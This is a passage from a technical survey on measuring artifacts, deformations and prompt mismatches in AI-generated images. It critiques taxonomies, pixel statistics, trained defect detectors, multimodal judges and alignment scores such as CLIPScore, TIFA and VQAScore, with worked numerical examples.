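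An error in automatic checking can also be recorded in the wrong category, as an error by the generator. The program first has to find and outline the objects, and if it misses one that is in the image, it reports that the generator failed to draw it. False reports of missing objects averaged about 0.06 per image in a sample where the program found and outlined the objects correctly, and 0.91 where it did not.

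Yang and Huang (2025), in *Taming the Tri-Space Tension*, sort hallucinations in text-to-image models into three categories. Semantic coherence concerns whether the picture shows the right kind of thing, such as a puppy rather than a cat. Structural alignment concerns layout and position. Knowledge grounding concerns facts and common sense, and their example of a failure is a carpet instead of a blanket. The scheme has no category for halos or grids, so it mostly subdivides high-level errors.

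Their evidence for exactly three categories is weak. They made 1,000 pairs of prompts and pictures, each with two coloured shapes in specified positions, and trained a diffusion model on them. They report that 27.8% of the model's pictures violated the prompt. They scored every picture on each of the three categories of error, then ran a clustering program that found three well-separated groups. But if most faulty pictures have one main error, scoring them on three chosen categories will tend to produce three groups, so the result doesn't show that someone who started without those categories would discover them.

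Yang and Huang also assign some errors to odd categories. They count a wrong colour as a failure of semantic coherence and a wrong shape as a failure of knowledge grounding. But drawing a triangle instead of a circle doesn't conflict with any fact about the world, and it seems closer to drawing a cat instead of a puppy. They also describe the model as unconditional, which normally means it takes no prompt, so it is unclear which prompt its pictures could have violated.

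### Agreement between annotators

If the levels are useful in practice, people should at least agree about the errors within each. In the data from Liang and colleagues, the three annotators gave identical scores for around 25% of the images and stayed within one point of each other for around 85%. Three people choosing at random from five scores would stay within one point only 23% of the time. That baseline is too low, though, because real scores bunch in the middle of the scale and would often be close by chance.

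Han, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *EvalMuse-40K*, annotated 40,000 images from 20 models with a score for alignment with the prompt, a yes-or-no label for each element of the prompt, and separate labels for structural problems in people, animals and objects. They report that alignment scores differed by less than one point in 75% of cases, but they probably mean one point or less, since the scale had five steps. When scores differed by two points or more, they collected a second set of annotations and averaged all of them. This makes the final scores more reliable than the initial scores from three people, but it doesn't explain why those people disagreed.

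It can be harder to agree on exactly what is wrong, and where. In *Mismatch Quest* (2023), three people checked computer-generated descriptions of mismatches between images and text, along with boxes showing their location. All three agreed in 66% of cases, and the benchmark includes only those. Some of the remaining cases may just have had bad descriptions, but a benchmark made only of unanimous cases will still tend to leave out the errors that are hardest to classify.

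Wojciechowicz and colleagues report agreement of 0.81 between two annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used Gemini to split the annotators' written descriptions into separate errors and match them, so the figure mainly measures whether both people noticed the same errors.

These figures come from different tasks and scales, and none tests the two-level division. A direct test would be to have several people assign each error on the same list to a level. Judging from the hard cases, they would probably agree about grids and missing dogs but disagree about hands and lettering.

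### Correlation between quality and alignment

Datasets of human ratings differ on whether to score visual quality and fit with the prompt separately. According to *Bringing Textual Prompt to AI-Generated Image Quality Assessment* (2024), which compares two early collections, raters for AGIQA-1K gave one score covering both, while AGIQA-3K has a score for each. *AIGIQA-20K*, a much larger collection made for a 2024 competition, went back to a combined score. In *AGHI-QA* (2025), 23 people rated pictures of humans using a separate slider for each judgement. *AIGCIQA2023* (2023) used three scores for its 2,400 images, adding authenticity to quality and correspondence with the prompt, and concluded that the three reflect different aspects of people's preferences.

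Scoring alignment and perceptual quality separately is worthwhile only if one can change without the other. *AI-Generated Image Quality Assessment Based on Task-Specific Prompt and Multi-Granularity Similarity* (2024) uses example images to argue that the two "do not strictly exhibit a positive correlation". A single beautiful picture of the wrong animal would be enough to prove this, but it wouldn't show how often the two scores disagree.

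Even a high correlation across a whole dataset can be misleading. Koltsov and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.78 between ratings of overall image quality and ratings of lettering, but warn that differences between generators can inflate such figures. In an invented example, an old generator makes four pictures with quality and alignment scores of (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and a new one makes four with (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 4) and (5, 5). The correlation between quality and alignment is 0 within each generator but 0.9 across all eight pictures, because the new generator is better at both.

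According to *APEX* (2026), the 2,982 images in AGIQA-3K come from ten generator settings, ranging from AttnGAN, which predates the dominance of diffusion models, to Midjourney and SDXL. A correlation between low-level and high-level quality across these images would largely show that newer systems had improved at both. To learn whether the two vary independently, researchers need to compare images from the same generator, preferably made from the same prompt.

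Liang and colleagues provide better evidence, because they tested how well different programs could predict each score. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, was given the picture but not the prompt. After training on the annotators' scores, its predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with plausibility but only 0.11 with alignment. This is what one would expect if people judge plausibility mostly from the picture and alignment by comparing it with the prompt. Scores from the reward model PickScore had a correlation of only 0.01 with plausibility but 0.35 with alignment. PickScore was trained only on comparisons between images made from the same prompt, so comparing its scores across prompts may understate what it can detect. Even so, the results suggest that a single preference score can miss one kind of error almost entirely.

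However, the two kinds of error often occur together. Of 995 test images, 69 had no mark for implausibility and 144 had no mark for a mismatched region, so at least 782 (79%) had both kinds of mark. The true share of images with serious errors of both kinds is surely smaller, since a mark from one annotator was enough and annotators tended to mark too many faces and hands. The images also came from models that are now old. A deformed hand and a missing dog are still different kinds of error when they occur in the same image, so the overlap doesn't undermine the division.

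### Keeping two levels or replacing them

Simplicity is a good reason to keep the division. Most people can understand "it looks wrong" and "it isn't what I asked for" without training, and two scores are easy to compare across models. A developer also learns more from two scores than from one. Liang and colleagues used their predicted plausibility score to select training images for another generator, Muse. Selecting by a combined score might have let in attractive pictures that matched their prompts but had bad hands. When six people compared the plausibility of images from Muse before and after retraining, they preferred the retrained model's picture in 52% of comparisons and the original's in 17%.

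The two groups also need different measuring tools. A program can look for grids and blur without reading the prompt, but it needs the prompt to detect a missing dog. Models form an image's layout before its details, which may be another reason to separate the groups. But this order depends more on how much of the image a feature covers than on the standard used to judge an error. A grid across the whole sky could still appear late, and the wrong colour on a tiny scarf is a high-level error no matter when the model sets it.

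The main argument for replacing the levels is that their names lead people to sort errors by the wrong criterion. One researcher may call a six-fingered hand low-level because it is a deformity, and another may call it high-level because seeing it requires an understanding of hands. Both could then report a reduction in "low-level hallucinations" while counting different errors. Finer schemes reduce this ambiguity, but annotators need more training, rare categories contain few examples, and categories designed for placing sofas in rooms don't transfer neatly to images generated from text alone.

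A better compromise would keep two main scores and name them after the standard each one applies. One would cover defects, which are wrong unless the prompt asks for them, and the other would cover mismatches with the prompt. The six-fingered hand would be a defect. The blue scarf would be a mismatch, and so would missing film grain, even though it is only a texture. Lettering would get a score for its appearance and, when the prompt specifies the words, another for its spelling. Unrequested objects would need a separate count, because whether a parasol on the beach is a fault depends on how much freedom the user meant to give the model.

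## Measuring artifacts and deformations

A separate score for defects is useful only if researchers can calculate it reliably. They apply formulas to the pixels, train networks on images with labelled defects, or ask a multimodal judge, a general model that answers questions about a picture. Most of these methods can detect a harsh halo, but a clean, well-lit hand with six fingers is much harder to detect.

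### Four statistics from the pixels

*Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* measures low-level hallucinations with four formulas. They use the brightness *I(x, y)* of each pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white, and require neither the prompt nor a trained network.

Laplacian variance measures sharpness. It compares each pixel with its four nearest neighbours:

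$$L(x,y) = \Big(\sum_{\text{4 neighbours}} I\Big) - 4I(x,y)$$

The score is the variance of *L* over the whole picture. *L* is zero where the shading is even, and it is large on either side of a sharp edge.

High-frequency energy is similar, but it uses all eight surrounding pixels and averages the size of the difference over the *N* pixels in the picture:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\Big|\,8I(x,y) - \sum_{\text{8 neighbours}} I\,\Big|$$

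The edge statistic is meant to detect halos. A standard program finds the edges and widens them by two pixels on each side. The score is the standard deviation of brightness in the resulting region *M*, whose mean brightness is *Ī*:

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,y)\in M}\big(I(x,y)-\bar{I}\big)^2}$$

The noise statistic uses only the smoothest 30% of the picture, *S*, and compares it with a slightly blurred copy, *G(I)*:

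$$\text{Noise} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\big|\,I(x,y) - G(I)(x,y)\,\big|$$

A single row of pixels shows how the first three behave. Suppose every row in the picture is the same, so the pixels above and below each pixel have the same value as it. *L* is then the left neighbour plus the right neighbour minus twice the pixel. For a clean step with pixel values 100, 100, 100, 160, 160, 160, *L* at the four central pixels is 0, 60, −60 and 0. The mean is 0, so the variance is (0 + 3,600 + 3,600 + 0) / 4 = 1,800.

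Over-sharpening makes the dark side of the edge darker and the light side lighter, which a viewer sees as a halo. Blurring spreads the step in brightness over several pixels. The table gives the scores for all three rows. The four central pixels represent the region around the edge.

| Row of pixels | Laplacian variance | High-frequency energy | Spread near the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: 100, 100, 100, 160, 160, 160 | 1,800 | 90 | 30.0 |
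| Halos: 100, 100, 90, 170, 160, 160 | 4,100 | 150 | 35.4 |
| Blurred: 100, 100, 120, 140, 160, 160 | 200 | 30 | 22.4 |

The halos raise all three scores, as they should. But the paper treats lower scores as better, and the blurred row gets the lowest scores, below those of the clean row. Blur is a real possibility in this kind of training, since the same paper shows blurred images from a rival method.

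High contrast can also make a clean edge score badly. A clean step from 100 to 200 has a Laplacian variance of 5,000, a high-frequency energy of 150 and a spread of 50. It scores at least as badly as the row with halos on every measure because its two sides differ more in brightness. The noise statistic can detect grain or a faint grid in a clear sky, but in a photograph of gravel even the smoothest 30% is gravel, so the statistic counts real texture as noise.

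These statistics are most useful for comparing images of the same subject, such as a model's output for one prompt before and after fine-tuning. A large rise in all of them is then fairly good evidence of over-sharpening. A fall could mean fewer artifacts or more blur, and someone has to look at the images to tell which.

None of the four measures detects a cleanly rendered six-fingered hand. If a portrait showed five fingers on each hand and one were moved from the left hand to the right without a visible join, the hands would have four and six fingers, but the picture would contain almost the same edges, skin and shadows. The scores would barely change because the formulas pool values from across the picture regardless of what they belong to. According to the paper, its statistics can't determine whether a detail is natural.

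### Scores for a whole set of images

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, pools information even more widely. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MagicMirror*, list it among the measures that researchers traditionally used to evaluate image generators. An image-recognition network converts each picture into a long list of numbers, called features. FID then compares the features of a set of generated pictures with those of a set of real ones:

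$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

*μ* is the average of the features in the real set (*r*) or the generated set (*g*), and *Σ* is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

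FID can't locate a defect because its formula uses only the averages and variations of image features across the whole set. If a sixth finger changes one feature by 1 unit, and one picture in 10,000 has a sixth finger, the average of that feature moves by 0.0001. The score is the same whichever picture contains the defect, and it doesn't show that the defect is in a hand. Even if hundreds of pictures had extra fingers and FID rose noticeably, odd colours or too few outdoor scenes could explain the rise just as well. This may help explain why Fu and colleagues found that the rate of counting hallucinations correlated only weakly with standard measures of image quality.

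### Detectors trained on labelled defects

A network can learn to find defects if people label enough examples. Overall ratings are the easiest labels to collect, but a low rating doesn't show whether the rater disliked the hand or the lighting. Wang and colleagues criticize preference scores for this reason, and also object that the dataset from Liang and colleagues marks every kind of defect the same way.

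Their own dataset therefore records the type of flaw. They collected 50,000 prompts and generated images with models such as FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Midjourney 6.1, which produced 343,269 labelled images. Annotators first decided whether an image was normal or flawed. They could give a flawed image several labels, such as abnormal human anatomy or an irrational interaction, which includes objects that merge where they should overlap. The share of flawed images ranged from 37.0% for FLUX.1-dev to 60.4% for Stable Diffusion 3.

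Wang and colleagues used these labels to train a detector called MagicAssessor, starting from a small open model that could already answer questions about images. It first learned from examples with written reasoning. It then went through GRPO, the same kind of training that developers use on image generators, with a reward for correct labels:

$$R = r_c\,(8r_0 + 4r_1 + 2r_2 + r_3)$$

The term *r₀* rewards the right output format, *r₁* the right verdict of normal or flawed, and *r₂* and *r₃* the right types and subtypes of defect. The factor *r_c* is 0 if the written reasoning contradicts the labels, which makes the whole reward 0.

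Training a detector this way risks reward hacking in the detector itself. Generated hands are so often wrong that a detector can do well by treating every hand as defective. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues added more pictures of correct hands and balanced each batch between normal images and the main types of defect. Without the balancing, the detector caught 97% of flawed images, but only 53% of the images it flagged were flawed. With the balancing, it caught 64% of flawed images, and 78% of the images it flagged were flawed.

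The first figure in each pair is recall, the share of flawed images that a detector flags. The second is precision, the share of flagged images that are really flawed. The usual summary, F1, combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Despite their differences, the two detectors had nearly the same F1, at 0.69 without balancing and 0.70 with it. If half of all images are flawed, a program that flags every image has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. An F1 of 0.7 therefore means little without the precision and recall.

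MagicAssessor did much better on defects in human anatomy (F1 of 0.73) and animals (0.62) than on defects in interactions (0.41) and the shapes of objects (0.35). Wang and colleagues attribute the low score for objects to their huge variety. Lamps, for example, vary in shape far more than hands do.

Wang and colleagues then used the detector to compare generators on 800 prompts. GPT-image-1 had the best overall score, 63.1 out of 100, but scored only 45 for human anatomy because the detector flagged or rejected 55% of its pictures of people. Some models produced pictures with the hands hidden or the person missing, which could have improved their scores. The researchers therefore asked for the subject explicitly in each prompt and counted a picture without it as flawed.

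### Finding the place as well as the defect

MagicAssessor gives labels for a whole image. A program that repairs a hand automatically also needs the hand's location, so some detectors are trained on boxes that people draw around defects. *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes two such detectors, one for six types of local defect and one for twelve types of global defect. The training set also includes ordinary photographs of people, with no boxes drawn on them, so that the detectors learn not to mark correct bodies as defective.

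*Is this Generated Person Existed in Real-world?* (2024) focuses on missing and extra body parts, again with twelve types. One of its test sets contains ordinary photographs from which body parts were removed automatically. The harder one contains hand-labelled frames from AI-generated videos, with both missing and extra parts.

The standard score for a predicted box is its intersection over union with the labelled box. Suppose an annotator draws a box of 100 by 100 pixels around a deformed hand, and the detector draws one of the same size 30 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 7,000 pixels and cover 13,000 in total, so the score is 0.54. With the common threshold of 0.5, this counts as a correct detection. If the box were 40 pixels off, the score would fall to 0.43, and the prediction would count as both a false alarm and a missed defect. Researchers then calculate precision and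 recall over boxes instead of images. For detectors that mark individual pixels, they can use the same overlap measure, or a correlation between the predicted map and the annotators' map, as Liang and colleagues did.

Detectors are still unreliable at locating defects. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested three specialised detectors on flawed images with four candidate boxes each, and counted the box where a detector's map was strongest as its choice. The best detector, LEGION, chose correctly for fewer than half of the images. The setup also forced the detectors to choose a box when an image had no defect, because their maps cannot indicate "none of these".

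### Testing detectors on other people's data

Detectors usually do best on the kind of data they were trained on. *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) tested existing detectors on five datasets of generated people, four of which have between 33,000 and 167,000 training images. HADM, the detector from the 2024 paper on human artifacts, had an F1 of 0.87 on its own dataset but 0.61 on frames from generated videos. A detector associated with those video frames had an F1 of 0.79 on them but 0.54 on HADM's dataset. The datasets differ in both generators and labelling rules, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the drop.

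Burgess and colleagues wanted to avoid labelling tens of thousands of images whenever generators change. Their system, ArtifactLens, uses general multimodal models without retraining them. It checks a picture separately for each type of defect, such as a deformed face or an extra arm. For each check, it crops the picture around each person and prompts the model with the crop and ten labelled examples, chosen for their similarity to the picture. It flags the picture if any check finds a defect in any crop.

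The table shows averages over the five datasets. The last row is calculated from the datasets' listed defect rates, which range from 65% to 71%.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| MagicAssessor | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| HADM | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| ArtifactLens with GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
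| ArtifactLens with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Flagging every picture | about 0.68 | 1.00 | about 0.81 |

ArtifactLens makes GPT-4o far more sensitive, and it still reaches an F1 of 0.74 with a few hundred labelled examples. But its best F1 is only about 0.01 higher than a program would get by flagging every picture. The system can distinguish good pictures from bad, because its precision is higher than the 0.68 that flagging everything would give. But the averages imply, very roughly, that it flags 60% of the good pictures, which would be a serious problem for a developer whose generator rarely makes mistakes.

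Some false alarms arise because a flag from any one specialist is enough to flag a picture. If seven specialists each wrongly flagged 5% of good pictures, and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag about 30%.

People don't always agree with the labels either. Burgess and colleagues asked ten people to look for hand defects in 600 images. Against the labels, the majority verdict had a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.62 and an F1 of 0.70. Agreement between pairs of people was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about small, blurred or partly hidden hands, crowded scenes and artistic styles.

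### Asking a multimodal judge

The quickest method is to give a picture to a multimodal judge and ask what is wrong with it, but the answer depends heavily on the question asked.

*Dual-Grained Policy Optimization* uses Qwen2.5-VL-72B as a judge to measure what it calls high-level hallucinations. The judge gets the image, the prompt and three reference pictures, which show too much detail, moderate detail and natural sharpening. It scores unnatural sharpening, irrelevant details and grid patterns from 0 to 5, and the paper reports the average of these scores.

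A six-fingered hand doesn't fit any of these headings, so a judge that followed the instructions literally would give it 0 on all three. Averaging can also hide a single severe defect. A picture with the worst possible grid and no other fault scores 5, 0 and 0, an average of 1.7, while a picture with a mild score of 2 on all three averages 2.0.

Zhang and colleagues tested judges on more recent images and a wider range of defects. They generated around 13,000 realistic pictures, mostly with Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2, and kept 356 that each had one obvious defect, such as an extra finger, a merged limb or an impossible reflection. They made another 119 by redrawing part of a body in a generated picture until it came out wrong. For comparison, they added 356 real photographs of similar scenes and the unaltered versions of the 119 redrawn pictures.

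The judge first had to say whether the picture had at least one "obvious abnormality", not just minor or debatable imperfections. In the other three questions, it had to choose the affected object or body part, the right box, and the right description of the defect, with "none of these" as an option each time. The judge answered all four questions separately, without seeing its earlier answers.

| Judge | Flawed images flagged | Real photographs cleared | All four answers right on flawed images |
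|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro found nearly every defect but also reported defects in half of the real photographs. GPT-5.4 erred the other way and rarely reported any. The smaller and cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the best balance between finding defects and avoiding false reports when the task was only to decide whether a picture had a defect.

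The human scores overstate how easy the task usually is, because Zhang and colleagues kept only questions on which three reviewers agreed. This excluded ambiguous hands like those on which people disagreed in Burgess and colleagues' study. The gap between people and judges on obvious defects is still large. These judges all date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Real photographs may also be easier to judge correctly than good generated pictures. The instructions told judges to treat any picture they took for a real photograph as free of artifacts, so a judge could pass this part of the test without looking for defects. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly rejected all the suggested defects in 96% of the real photographs, but in less than 1% of the generated pictures that had not yet been damaged. Those pictures could have had other small faults, but they did not have the suggested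 defects. The judge may have identified the pictures as generated and accepted the suggested defects for that reason.

False alarms matter more as generators improve. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 pictures, 50 of which have an obvious defect. At the rates in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag all 50, along with about 470 good pictures. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would flag 42 of the flawed pictures and 64 good ones. Both would probably do worse in practice, since good generated pictures seem to cause more false alarms than photographs do.

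Judges miss some defects they can detect because they are too cautious about reporting them. GPT-5.4 did better when the question assumed that there might be a defect and asked where it was than when it asked whether there was one. When Burgess and colleagues had models write instructions for the judges, the models tended to recommend flagging a defect only when confident, but the judges did better when told to flag it even when unsure. A developer can therefore trade missed defects against false alarms by changing the wording, and two studies that word the question differently may get very different results from the same judge.

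Identifying AI-generated images is a different task from finding artifacts, although researchers sometimes use it to test whether judges notice artifacts. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), six judges tried to identify AI-generated faces. On average, they recognised only 50.4% of those from Gemini 3, about the same as guessing. They often missed structural artifacts, but some generated faces may have no defects, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is bad at finding them.

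### Counting and anatomy

Judges without special training are particularly poor at detecting abnormal human anatomy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o found only 22% of the images with this flaw and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 47%, compared with 62% for MagicAssessor. Larger models were not always better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL flagged 13% of all flawed images, while the 7-billion version flagged 36%.

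*Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) asked judges, including GPT-4o, to draw boxes around one type of defect at a time. Most of the boxes were too imprecise to score. When the researchers counted any box as a detection, the judges did no better than guessing on most of the seven types. The exception was symbols, perhaps because models are trained so much on reading text.

Newer judges do better at counting. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 judges on questions about images from 22 generators. On counting questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 92.0% right, GPT-5.2 76.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 73.1%. The best and worst of five human experts both got 88.5%. These percentages suggest the test had only about 26 counting questions. Each one was therefore worth nearly four points, so Gemini's lead over the experts means little. The other two judges' lower scores are a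 reason not to rely on them for counting fingers.

The ranking changed when the questions were about structural defects. Gemini 3 Pro got 66% right, GPT-5.2 got 65% and Claude Opus 4.5 got 52%. Several smaller open models, including MiniCPM-V 4.5 with 77%, beat all three. Another, Ovis2.5-9B, improved from 75% to 82% after training on similar questions. Choosing a judge for its general ability could therefore be a mistake. The human experts got only 65% to 68%, so some of the "wrong" answers may reflect reasonable disagreement about what counts as a defect.

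Judges also tend to report what a picture should show instead of what it shows. Zhao and colleagues wrote two answers to each question, one based on what was visible and one based on what the prompt was meant to produce. Although the judges never saw the prompt, their accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower when the two answers differed, and 89% of their errors in those cases matched the intended answer. A person who expects a hand to have five fingers may make the same mistake.

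The 89% figure probably exaggerates this tendency. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so if the visible answer was "yes" and the intended one was "no", every error matched the intention. Zhao and colleagues also point out that pictures that depart from the prompt may be harder to judge. The drop in accuracy is better evidence, although this difficulty could also contribute to it.

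A further experiment tested whether a judge could help repair images. Ovis2.5-9B, after its extra training, inspected each image for quality problems, wrote instructions for an image editor, then inspected the result and repeated the process. With both editors tested, images scored lower on all six quality measures after repeated editing than after a single edit without the judge. In the examples examined, one editor gradually covered the image with coloured blocks, and the other added dense speckles and broken edges.

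## Measuring whether the image matches the prompt

Researchers have compared prompts with images in four main ways: measuring overall similarity, detecting objects, asking a list of questions, and asking one question about the whole prompt.

Suppose a user asks for "two red apples left of a blue cup" and the image shows three red apples left of a white cup, with an orange beside them. None of the four methods accounts for all three mistakes: the extra apple, the wrong cup colour and the unrequested orange.

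### Overall similarity

The oldest of these methods uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP turns an image into a list of 512 numbers and a text into another list of the same length. Its training moved the two lists closer together when the text belonged to the image and further apart when it didn't. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this closeness into a score:

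$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

Here *c* is the list for the text and *v* is the list for the image. The cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction. In practice it ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying it by 2.5 spreads the scores from 0 to 1.

Hessel and colleagues designed the score to evaluate captions of existing photographs, and it was good at detecting when a caption named the wrong object. In one test, they compared each correct caption with a copy that had one wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" instead of "bicycle". The correct caption scored higher 87.2% of the time.

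The score is much less useful when an image has the right properties on the wrong objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on synthetic pictures of two objects, each with a correct caption and one that swapped the objects' properties. For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, the swapped caption would be "a blue square and an orange triangle". CLIP chose the correct caption 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three sets of pictures, close to chance. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) had already found that several models scored at or below chance on tests of properties, relations and word order.

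A simplified model shows why this happens. If CLIP's list for a caption were just the sum of a list for each word, the two captions would have identical lists:

$$\text{orange} + \text{square} + \text{blue} + \text{triangle} = \text{blue} + \text{square} + \text{orange} + \text{triangle}$$

CLIP scores how well an image matches a text by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. To distinguish captions that swap two objects' colours, it has to record which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read an object's colour from CLIP's list for an image or a text alone. On one set of pictures with eight possible colours, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for texts. CLIP therefore does record this, but loses most of the information when it compares an image with a text. A simple adjustment to the text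 lists, learned partly from swapped captions, recovered some of that information.

CLIPScore is still fast and takes little compute, but it is now used mostly as a baseline for newer methods. It gives the apple picture a single number, which doesn't show whether the count, the cup or the orange lowered the score. The picture might also score almost as well with the prompt "two blue apples left of a red cup". Chen and colleagues say in their survey that CLIPScore also misses fine-grained errors in generated medical images.

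### Object detection

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) splits the judgement of whether an image matches its prompt into separate checks. Its 553 prompts come from six templates: a single object, two different objects, two to four objects of one kind, an object of a given colour, two objects in given positions, and two objects of different colours.

A detector trained on COCO, a collection of labelled photographs covering 80 kinds of object, first outlines the objects in the image. The program then counts them and checks their positions by comparing the centres of their boxes. To check a colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP to choose the best colour. CLIP's weakness matters less here because there is only one object to match with a colour. An image passes only if it passes every check.

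Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval's results with human judgements of 1,200 images. GenEval matched the human judgements 83% of the time and CLIPScore 80%, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. GenEval's advantage over CLIPScore was larger on counting, at 22 percentage points.

GenEval has no template that combines number, colour and position, so the full apple prompt falls outside it. Simpler prompts show what its checks would make of the picture:

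- "A photo of two apples": fail, because there are three.
- "A photo of a red apple and a blue cup": fail, because the cup is white.
- "A photo of an apple and a cup": pass, because both kinds of object are present.

COCO includes oranges, so the detector would probably find the orange too. The score simply doesn't use that information.

### A question for each part of the prompt

TIFA, another method from 2023, replaces the fixed templates with questions. According to Lim and colleagues, a language model writes questions and answers from the prompt, and a multimodal judge then answers the questions by looking at the image. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, give the score as the share of answers that match:

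$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]$$

*N* is the number of questions, *aᵢ* the expected answer and *âᵢ* the judge's answer. The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The apple prompt has six parts to check:

| Question | Makes sense only if there are | Correct answer for the image |
|---|---|---|
| Are there apples? | – | Yes |
| Are there exactly two apples? | Apples | No, three |
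| Are the apples red? | Apples | Yes |
| Is there a cup? | – | Yes |
| Is the cup blue? | A cup | No, white |
| Are the apples left of the cup? | Apples and a cup | Yes |

Four of the six answers are "yes", so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Under GenEval's all-or-nothing rule, it would be 0. Neither score would change without the orange.

The score also depends on whether the language model's questions cover everything in the prompt. If none of them covered the cup's colour, the same picture would score 4/5. Kamath and colleagues see this as a particular problem for prompts with many parts.

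The second column of the table comes from the Davidsonian Scene Graph, an improvement also from 2023. It breaks the prompt into small statements and records which ones depend on others. If the answer to "Is there a cup?" is no, every question that depends on the cup counts as failed.

The dependency rule matters when an object is missing. Suppose the picture had a blue bowl instead of the white cup. A judge might correctly answer that there is no cup, but then treat the bowl as the cup when asked about its colour and position. Without the rule, the picture would score 4/6, the same as before. With the rule, only "apples" and "red" count as correct, and the score falls to 2/6.

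Saxon et al. (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, found that several question-based scores, including TIFA and the Davidsonian Scene Graph, did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, although unlike CLIPScore they show what went wrong. The test gives each method a prompt and a set of images with more and more errors, then checks whether the scores put the images in the right order. The question-based scores did particularly poorly on the hard cases, which were mistakes that image generators had made naturally.

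Judges have improved since then, but recent papers still use both ideas. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) uses TIFA-style questions for simple checks, and the answers agreed with people's 94.7% of the time. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) scores some images with questions that depend on one another.

### One question about the whole prompt

VQAScore, from 2024, avoids the need to divide the prompt into parts. It asks a multimodal judge, "Does this image show two red apples left of a blue cup?" and tells it to answer yes or no. The score is the probability that the judge gives to "yes":

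$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{image, question})$$

VQAScore is low when the judge model rates the cup as almost certainly white, and in the middle when it rates blue and grey as about equally likely. TIFA would mark each judgement as either right or wrong. But like CLIPScore, VQAScore is a single number, so it doesn't show which part of the picture lowered it.

Kamath and colleagues combined the two approaches in Soft-TIFA, which asks about each part of the prompt separately but keeps the probability the judge gives each correct answer instead of rounding it to 0 or 1. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities for the apple picture: "apples" 0.98, "two" 0.10, "red" 0.97, "cup" 0.95, "blue" 0.05 and "left of" 0.90. Their ordinary average is 0.66, close to TIFA's 4/6. Their geometric mean, the sixth root of their product, is 0.40. The geometric mean falls sharply when any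 one part is wrong, so it behaves more like the all-or-nothing rule.

The researchers compared the methods using people's verdicts on whether each image was completely correct. For each method, they calculated how often a randomly chosen correct image would score higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. With the same judge, the figure was 94.5% for the geometric version of Soft-TIFA, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. These differences are fairly small.

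VQAScore also became less reliable as image generators changed. Kamath and colleagues tested it with three judges released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each worked well on images from generators older than itself, but worse on images from newer ones. Soft-TIFA's reliability declined less, possibly because questions about a single object are easier to answer when the kind of image is unfamiliar.

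Its scores still don't measure the percentage of correct images. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the geometric version gave an average score of 44.6, while people judged only 31.0% of the images completely correct.

### Omitted, altered and added content

The apple example contains two kinds of mismatch, and the version with the bowl adds a third:

- Omitted content is something the prompt requires but the image lacks, such as the cup in the version with the bowl.
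- Altered content is present but wrong, such as the white cup.
- Added content is something the prompt doesn't mention, such as the orange.

The third apple is both an addition and an alteration. The question "Are there exactly two apples?" detects it only because the prompt gave a number. If the prompt had asked only for "red apples", a dozen would have matched it.

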